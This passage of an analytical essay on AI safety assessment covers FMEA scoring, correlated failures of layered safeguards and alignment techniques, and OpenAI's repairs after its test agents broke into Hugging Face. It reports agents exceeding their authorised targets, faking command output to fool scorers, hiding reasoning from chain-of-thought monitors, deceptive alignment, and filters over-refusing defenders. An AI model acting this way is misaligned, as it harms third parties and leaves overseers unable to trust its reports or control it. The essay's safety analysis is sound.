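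In 2019 the group and its German counterpart, VDA, replaced the product of the three scores in their joint handbook with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up the scores in a table, which gives a rating of High, Medium or Low. Severity influences the rating most, then occurrence, then detection. If the rating is High, the team must act or write down why the existing precautions are enough. In the invented example, the weapon request is rated High and the chemistry questions are rated Medium.

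Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of scores. A rule requiring action whenever the product reached 100 would have applied to 5,141 sets, while 3,199 had a High rating. The rule would have missed 249 of those 3,199. Real scores probably aren't spread evenly from 1 to 10, as the simulated ones were, so these proportions may not hold in practice.

Action Priority also has a weakness when the worst failures have never happened. If the occurrence score is 1, the rating is always Low, even if severity and detection both score 10. This makes sense for a car part whose design rules out the failure, but a team judging an AI system might give a catastrophe a 1 merely because nobody has seen it yet. With an occurrence score of 2 and a severity score of 10, the rating depends entirely on the detection score, where 8 gives High, 5 gives Medium and 4 gives Low. A team that trusts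 its monitoring too much could therefore score detection too low and decide not to act.

Large carmakers including GM, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen now accept the new handbook, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. The older method is still used elsewhere. For example, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* multiplies the three scores and ranks risks by the result.

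### Applying the method to AI

The chipmaker NVIDIA scores AI hazards in a similar way. Its framework, described in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, not on how many people are hurt or how badly.

The flaw in the car industry's old method is therefore worse here. A very unlikely hazard can score at most 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous and almost impossible to detect. A frequent, intermittent nuisance that is fairly hard to detect can also score 16.

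*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that it is unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the scores for each component. The framework's own example supports this objection, because it gives disinformation a score of 49 before any precautions and 5 afterwards, but no combination of the permitted values produces 49. In NVIDIA's defence, the example is only a template, and Simkin and colleagues say that comparisons between risks are more useful than exact numbers. NVIDIA also puts any frontier model in its highest risk category under a separate rule, and an independent committee has to approve the risk assessment for models in that category.

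Occurrence is the hardest score to give for AI. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the established practice for safety-critical software is to build it with increasingly rigorous methods instead of relying on a measured failure rate. A filter's misses are even less like random breakdowns, because attackers look for them.

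*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a worked entry for a much more speculative failure, "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. The component is a training method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the cause is that training rewards answers that fool the human raters. The entry rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". That description is fair, but a team that had to turn the occurrence rating into a number from 1 to 10 would mostly be guessing.

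Pan and colleagues avoid this problem in their version for AI, which lists causes, warning signs and precautions for each failure mode without multiplying scores. One entry covers tests that escape their containment. The causes include reduced safeguards and unintended internet access, the warning signs include traffic crossing the test's boundary, and the precautions include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation. Anyone who filled in this row before OpenAI's hacking test would have had to ask who was watching the traffic. The table is less useful for deciding which failure mode to address first.

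FMEA can also help sort alarms once a system is running. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, monitored an early AI system for auditing accounts over 220 runs on artificial documents. They rated each finding by severity, and fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. This cut the number of findings people had to read by a factor of 43.

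A reduction like that is useful only if what is left for people to review includes the important problems. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of the documents, and their monitors could not tell those documents from clean ones. They attribute this to basic faults in how the system's parts fitted together, which obscured everything else. The monitoring was still useful, because it found one such fault in every run. But the 43-fold reduction is not evidence that the system's errors reached a human.

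### When the people blocked are the defenders

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate among people whose work resembles an attack. In the invented example, suppose security staff send 10,000 of the ten million requests and the strict filter wrongly blocks half of them. Those 5,000 refusals are only a tenth of all the false alarms, so the overall rate can still be 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2025, when their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

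In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run themselves. The attacking agents' filters were off, so they were not blocked in this way. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software.

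In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues more generally that whenever a model refuses a request during a live attack, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand. Attackers can simply choose a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, could switch models quickly, but most companies could not. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. He thinks the restrictions used to be worth accepting in exchange for much better models, but that open models have since closed most of the gap.

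This objection is serious because it affects the harm done by misses as well as by false alarms. As in the Fable 5 dispute, a miss adds little danger if the same answer is available elsewhere. The filter then mostly inconveniences defenders, and even a low rate of false alarms is too high. But the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence than critics suggest. The refusals delayed the analysis but did not stop it. The attackers were also a developer's own test agents, so the case doesn't show how well criminals manage with the models they can get.

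Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that by August OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards on its most advanced models, citing the growing risks as these models get better at hacking.

People who put rare catastrophes first can also argue that the danger from open models is hardly a reason to remove the guardrails from the best models too. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned in November that frontier capability is now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". But a new model that is ahead of every open one gives attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere, and a filter can at least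 withhold those while defenders repair their software. A refused request usually delays somebody by hours, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

This reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a missed danger is bad enough, it would justify the strictest filter available, even the 2025 prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Customers would leave, and the developer might then switch the filter off, so the added strictness would end up removing the protection. The size of the catastrophe also has to be multiplied by the chance that the extra strictness would prevent it, which may be tiny if other models would give the same help.

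The right balance probably differs between subjects. Few people urgently need detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and one successful attack could kill a great many people, so a strict filter seems right there even if it annoys some biologists. In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same information as attackers, and need it quickly. A filter based only on the request will often confuse the two groups, whatever its threshold.

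Checking who is asking may help more. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected defenders. This approach helps a company under attack only if it already has approval, since applying during a break-in would cause further delay. The developer could also miss a different danger, an attacker using an approved organisation's account.

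## Whether several measures fail together

Developers generally accept that each of their measures will sometimes fail, and rely on having more than one. For example, an attacker using an approved organisation's account would get past an identity check, so a developer might also watch how approved customers use the model. A second measure adds little unless it tends to work when the first one fails.

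### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means protecting against the same harm with several measures, so that people stay safe even if some fail. For example, engineers build nuclear plants to run reliably, but they also install surveillance systems and prepare emergency responses. Dung and Mai point out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle when they describe their safety work.

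The best-known illustration of this idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed in steps over about ten years (Larouzee and Le Coze, *Good and bad reasons*, 2020). Each slice of cheese is a safety measure, and each hole is a condition in which that measure fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on a US health agency's website, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals have conventions for marking left and right on X-rays, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and staff check the mark against the medical record in the operating room. But suppose a clerk enters the wrong knee in the record. The surgeon may then sign the wrong knee, and the staff would find that the mark matches the record, so one mistake would defeat two of the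 three safeguards.

### What independence is worth

A system whose only safety measure fails in 1% of dangerous situations fails in 1% of them. Dung and Mai compare this with ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the measures fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same situations, the chance is still one in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

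Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose 1% of situations defeat all ten measures, and the measures fail independently in the other 99%. Each measure still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail in about 9.1% of those. The chance that *n* measures all fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091^*n*.

| Number of measures | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1% of situations defeat every measure | All fail, if they always fail together |
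|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

In the middle case, the first three measures bring the failure rate down to 1.07%, and the other seven only reduce it to 1.00%. Adding more measures can't bring it below 1%, but handling half of the situations that defeat every measure would cut it to about 0.5%.

Testing each measure separately would not reveal which case applies, since each one fails 10% of the time in all of them. Testers have to run the measures on the same dangerous situations and count how often all of them fail. The test doesn't have to be enormous, because in 1,000 situations they should see about ten joint failures in the middle case and almost certainly none if the measures are independent. But it has to include the kinds of situation that defeat every measure, and those may be the ones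 nobody has thought of.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study of which AI safety techniques share failure modes. They could not test the techniques together, because some exist only as proposals or small demonstrations. Instead, they reasoned about which conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for building safe models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. In AI-feedback training, a second model replaces some or all of the raters and judges answers against a written set of principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor, such as a human, trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. All three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models.

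The other four would require bigger changes or work on a different part of the model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner, on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a human splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process. In representation engineering, developers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals.

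| Failure mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| Safety tax | Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique |
| Capability gains | AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps |
| Early deception | Models begin pretending to share their developers' goals early in training |
| Collusion | AI systems cooperate to undermine checks in which one oversees another |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on something narrow makes the model misbehave in many other ways |
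| Hard evaluation | Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it |
| Dangerous generalisation | A model behaves well in situations like those in its safety training but not elsewhere |

In the next table, which restates Dung and Mai's results, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
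|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

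Human-feedback training has five failure modes, and AI-feedback training shares all of them. So, according to the table, adding AI feedback to human feedback gives a developer no protection against any condition that defeats human feedback alone. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, even if both of the unclear entries turn out to be failures, though Dung and Mai don't discuss that pair.

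Collusion between AI systems can't corrupt human feedback, because the scores come directly from people. It could corrupt AI feedback, a similar technique, if the model that writes the answers worked with the model that scores them.

Capability gains can undermine both human feedback and AI feedback, but in different ways. People can't reward true statements if they can't tell whether the statements are true, so human feedback stops working once a model is far enough beyond its raters. AI feedback can improve along with the models. But Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges, and a sudden jump in capability between generations could create such a gap.

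Debate gets a "no" for early deception because mathematical results show that honest strategies win under idealised assumptions. If those results carry over to practice, one debater could expose the other's deception. But a human still has to follow the argument, and Dung and Mai doubt that humans could do this at every level of AI ability. They compare the human judges to gorillas judging a debate between humans.

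Representation engineering looks promising against emergent misalignment because researchers have linked that problem to internal features that resemble an "evil" character, which developers might detect and suppress. But developers apply the technique only after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that became deceptive earlier might evade it. Training against the internal readings could also teach the model to deceive more effectively. Scientist AI avoids deception in principle, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive.

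### When a less reliable technique is the better addition

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over techniques that fail less often but in the same conditions as the rest. Suppose, for example, that a developer has a technique that fails in 10% of dangerous situations and wants to add a second. Technique B fails in only 5%, but the first technique also fails in all of those. Technique C fails in 20%, independently of the first. Adding B leaves 5% of dangerous situations in which both techniques fail, while adding C leaves 2%, so C is the better addition even though it fails four times as often on its own.

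The safety tax is a reason against following this advice. If every developer would adopt B, but C is so expensive that only half would adopt it, then C leaves half of them with a 2% failure rate and the other half with 10%, an average of 6%. C would reduce the average failure rate more than B only if more than 62.5% of developers adopted it.

Judging by the table, this conflict seems common. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have a low safety tax because they build on the established training process, and Dung and Mai trace most of their shared failure modes to that same process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of those failure modes because they work quite differently, but this also gives them a high safety tax. In iterated amplification, a person has to break down every task. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for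 the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to use something else. Similarly, hardly anyone would obey a ban on building AI more capable than the systems of 2010, even though it would prevent a catastrophe if everyone did.

Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept the drawbacks of safer techniques when competing companies would not, and that governments could make companies more willing to accept them. They also recommend keeping alternative techniques in reserve. For instance, if models began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from already having a training method that makes this less likely.

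For companies, they are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. At least one of the two techniques holds up against every failure mode in the table except dangerous generalisation, and neither seems to require as large a sacrifice as Scientist AI. But nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice, or whether adding a little debate training to the usual process would prevent early deception.

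### Testing the table

The entries in the table are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries also contradict the text of their preprint. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and to collusion between AI systems working on different parts of a task, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. They describe capability gains as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark in the table. The conference version, published in July 2026, has all of the same mismatches.

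If the text is right and the table is wrong, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and shares three with AI-feedback training instead of one. This weakens one of Dung and Mai's main recommendations. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these approaches have the fewest failure modes, but representation engineering has only two, the same number the table lists for iterated amplification, and a much lower safety tax.

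Another error makes the combination of debate and representation engineering look slightly better than it should. Dung and Mai write in their discussion that representation engineering is prone to early deception "but not to the others", which leaves out dangerous generalisation. This is the only failure mode the two techniques share, and it affects six of the seven techniques. It also has some of the best evidence, such as the models that passed standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a question resembled their bad training data.

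The corrections don't change the two main comparisons. Human and AI feedback still share five failure modes, and debate and representation engineering still share one. But counting shared failure modes is a crude way to measure overlap, because the table doesn't show how likely each condition is to arise. One likely condition is more dangerous than five that almost never arise. A "yes" in the table can also mean anything from a certain breakdown to a possible one.

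The table can also overstate the overlap. If AI keeps improving quickly but steadily, human feedback might stop working while AI feedback keeps up, even though both have a "yes" for capability gains. Splitting that column into "extreme ability" and "sudden jumps" would separate the two techniques.

The problem may also be worse than it looks, because safety measures could fail for many developers at once. Whether models become deceptive early in training, for example, depends largely on how AI training works, so the answer could apply to many models. If they do become deceptive early, the measures could fail for every developer who relies on some combination of human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering.

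Dung and Mai deliberately left out filters, monitoring and tests, which they regard as promising additions because these measures work differently from training. The measures may still share failure modes with training and with each other. For instance, a model's awareness that it is being tested can weaken every test of its behaviour at once.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in language models that answer ordinary questions. This matters for safety because AI feedback and many monitoring systems use one model to check another, and the check catches little if both models make the same mistakes.

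*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that pairs of models both got wrong, using results from 349 models in one dataset and 71 in another. The models often chose the same wrong answer. Pairs agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. Developers who want a good monitor will naturally choose an accurate model, which may therefore share more blind spots with the model it monitors.

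In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine leading models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000. They were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000, about 1,300 times as often.

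Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39). Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time.

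Some items may be hard for everyone. Kohli used disagreement between people to measure difficulty and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset. But a sentence can confuse language models without dividing people, so this measure probably misses some of the difficulty. Some answers counted as errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Other studies have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any one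 of them.

Most safety measures also work without a majority vote. A single filter can usually block a request, so the important figure is how often every measure misses the same one. All 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the legal questions, while the best model failed on 9.5%. Even highly correlated measures can therefore be worth stacking. Stacking also causes more false alarms, because any measure can block a harmless request by mistake. In Kohli's panel, at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the items, although not every such error would be a false alarm.

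### Different families or better models

A common suggestion is to use a monitor from a different developer than the model it watches. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this and found surprisingly little benefit. They start from a standard formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

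*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is what chance alone would produce, and the second is what correlated errors add. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both would accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead would lower it to 6.8%.

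Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, using probes that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell again. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A developer would therefore learn much more by testing particular pairs than by following a rule to combine models from different companies.

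Using probes to read the models' internal activity did not make their errors more independent, either. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% when judged by their written answers and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

These results limit Dung and Mai's advice but don't refute it. A technique that fails more often can still be worth having, as in the example with technique C, but only if its failure modes are very different from those of the other techniques. Two language models from different companies probably don't differ enough, but a sandbox and a language model might.

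Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. A model trained to be consistent would make mostly this second kind of error, so finding no contradictions is little evidence that its answers are correct.

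The studies covered facts, language, law and shopping, and none of them measured how often models miss the same dangerous request or action. They do suggest a gap in Dung and Mai's list, because its collusion column covers AI systems that cooperate against their overseers, but two models can miss the same error without cooperating. The risk may be greatest in AI-feedback training when the model and its judge start as copies of the same model. Researchers have shown that this setup works.

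### Leveson's objection to layers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that layered models encourage people to treat failures as independent when they have a common cause. Her 2011 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, cites the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant's refrigeration unit, water spouts, flare tower, vent scrubber and several monitoring instruments were all protections, and all were out of action at the same time.

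The same pressure to save money can disable one protection after another. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, blames the accident on inadequate maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure, which had led to some of those five protections being off. If each had been out of operation a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been out together one time in 100,000. An engineer who assumed such independence would therefore have concluded that the accident was almost impossible.

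She gives another example from a US Air Force system that had a relief valve and a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, saw the indicator lights come on, and so didn't use the backup. The lights showed only that the valve had power. It had not opened, and there was an explosion. Engineers had correctly calculated that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered the wiring of the lights, which the operator relied on to decide whether to use the backup.

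In OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026, the decision to measure what the models could do without restrictions removed the production filters, the system prompt and the automatic review together. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate the risk of losing all three would have been meaningless, because they were all off for the same reason. OpenAI has since called for independent controls.

Leveson's objection to the Swiss cheese model goes beyond independence. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes it as just an older chain-of-events model drawn differently, and says it overemphasizes human error and leaves out design errors. Losses can also occur when every component works as its designers intended. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, Waymo's cars requested help as programmed, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

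She prefers to treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide which limits a system must stay within, then examine what keeps it there, including managers' decisions and the information that reaches operators. Adding layers can make the system harder to control. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) rejects the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some systems are too dangerous to build, but agrees with him that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. For instance, someone who trusts a sandbox may feel safer switching off a filter.

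Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Leveson has misunderstood Reason's model. She compares it to a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. Reason assumed almost the opposite, that when one barrier fails the next will normally hold. The fuller version of Reason's diagram also traces the holes in the barriers to organisational decisions, sometimes made years earlier. Hopkins accepts that barriers are often not independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the others, but says "this is not the fault of the model". Larouzee and Le Coze also conclude that the model remains relevant, partly because high-risk industries still use it.

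Hopkins seems right about what the model allows, but Leveson also seems right that it easily misleads. Reason wrote that the chance of a path through every defence at once was "very small indeed", which is true only if the defences are reasonably independent. The two critics are close on the practical question, because Hopkins also thinks that major accidents happen when barriers that should have been in place were not, and that a small number of organisational causes often explain why.

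Dung and Mai use the Swiss cheese model to ask whether safety measures would fail together, so they avoid the mistake that worries Leveson most. But nearly all of their failure modes concern the AI systems, and only the safety tax concerns the organisation that builds them. A developer could add other conditions to their table, such as a launch deadline, a budget cut, an outage in a shared service or a mistake by a common supplier. These are often easier to check than whether a future model will be deceptive. For example, OpenAI could have checked before its hacking test how many of its sandboxes depended on the same package service.

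## Repairing, replacing or withdrawing after a failure

A developer whose safety measure has failed can repair it, replace it with a different kind of measure, or withdraw the system it was protecting. Repair keeps the product working and makes most sense when someone has found a specific cause, as with the Fable 5 filter that Anthropic retrained in under three weeks. If a measure keeps failing for the same underlying reason, more patches won't help much, and a measure that works differently is more likely to work. Withdrawal protects people immediately but also takes away the system's benefits. It is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe or a decent alternative already exists.

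### OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's quick repair of its package service in early July 2026 lasted about a day, because it closed one hole and left the agents with the same reasons to look for another. Under the much broader plan it published in August, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services those machines can reach. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test.

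Some of the changes address why the agents misbehaved. In the July test, nothing rewarded an agent for reporting that a task seemed impossible. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

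The most useful change may be a new rule about alarms. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the staff had confirmed that agents were moving through the network and still let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to stop it if OpenAI rated the alarm as severe enough. In August the company was still working out its severity levels.

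The rule should also make the response faster. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin shutting down the test. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Hacking tests set off many alarms. The rule that staff must stop a test whenever they are unsure whether an alarm is real gives them a reason to decide quickly that it is false, especially if most previous alarms were. Whether the rule works despite this depends largely on the monitors' false alarm rate, which OpenAI did not include in its report.

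### Three estimates made in hindsight

OpenAI also estimated how three of its other safeguards would have performed if they had been running in July.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and software used in its products | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | Preliminary experiments on a test built after the incident |
| Automatic review of risky actions by a second model | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined | Recorded runs from the incident |
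| The current chain-of-thought monitoring | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face | Retrospective checks on the incident |

The 100-fold figure compares agents that had a product's instructions with agents that had the shorter, more generic ones OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in its summary and in one passage of the technical report, but as Codex, its coding agent, in a later passage. In all three places, it says only that the tendency "can" fall this far. The baseline is also hard for outsiders to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents.

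If the figure is roughly right, the safeguard is worth adding, because a page of instructions takes almost no effort to add. It still would not have made the test safe. About 700 agents joined the attack, and a hundredth of that is seven. According to METR, one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face's server, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method, so seven agents might have been enough. But agents recruited each other through the message board, so with far fewer willing agents the attack might never have started.

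OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat does not mention using the product instructions in future hacking tests. Unless OpenAI uses them anyway, the 100-fold drop is evidence about its products but not much evidence about the setting where the break-in happened.

The estimate for automatic review is more useful for detection than for prevention. If the reviewer flags most of the dangerous actions in every run, it almost certainly flags at least one, which is enough to alert somebody. To prevent an attack, it has to stop every seriously harmful action, and agents that run for days can keep trying until one gets through. In OpenAI's products, the reviewer either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. A test with 1,200 agents has no users to confirm actions, and if staff had to do it instead, they could easily face a queue like the one Waymo's staff had in the power cut.

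OpenAI adds that its production filters would have flagged the agents' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe, but they would have flagged honest solutions too.

The claim about monitoring is the most impressive of the three, but an alert "more than a day" before the Hugging Face break-in would have come too late for another victim. Axios reports that the agents also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. According to OpenAI's timeline, they ran their first commands there at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, about 44 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed secrets to them. The alert would have come 25 hours before the Hugging Face break-in.

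OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the test went on. Another alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The July alert might have been harder to dismiss, because unusual network traffic triggered the June one, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor can show staff where an agent wrote that it was attacking a real company. But the rule about pausing seems more useful than the extra day.

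All three estimates have the same weakness as Cruise's claim that its recall would have kept the taxi still, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Before OpenAI searched its old records, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It would be surprising if such a monitor missed that incident. A fairer test would be to leave the monitor unchanged, run it on incidents that come to light later, and count its false alarms on ordinary work.

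### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the break-in, might have been able to test these estimates, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and did not see its report before publication.

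Their independence therefore makes the account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July more credible, but it doesn't support the claim that the repairs work. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings and helped identify improvements, and OpenAI's own safety committees reviewed the plan. But OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser, and OpenAI has not published a test of the repairs by anyone else.

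One METR finding bears on the repairs. In more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, so the record showed something that had not happened. The agents were trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. The investigators saw only fakes that were obvious trials, and they found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only the attempts to edit records afterwards, which METR also found had failed. Either way, OpenAI's repair relies heavily on monitors that read these records, and the agents were already experimenting with falsifying the records.

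### A perfect score on the new test

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first major test of the training part of the repair. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in the software surrounding the test, where an agent could reach it only by going beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

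That is a big improvement on the behaviour that caused the break-in, and training very probably contributed to it. But OpenAI built the test around an incident it knew well, and had been training against that kind of behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests, including this one if it recognised the trap. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about how the test related to the model's training and to the incident. It also cautioned there that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

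The UK AI Security Institute soon reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Since the fault was absent in one test but worse than before in another, the repair seems to have been narrower than the 0% result suggests.

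The monitoring part of the repair may give much less than the day's warning OpenAI estimated if a model doesn't write openly about what it is doing. That estimate came from agents that wrote quite openly. Transformer, an AI news site, reported from the system card that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

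Better network isolation and a rule that makes people stop a test should still help, whatever a model is thinking. Those two parts of the plan look more likely to keep working than the parts that depend on models continuing to reveal their intentions.

### Replacing refusals with ignorance

Repair works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but users can train the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copies to install a better safeguard. Because refusal training fails for the same reason each time, researchers have looked to replace it with models that never learned the dangerous knowledge.

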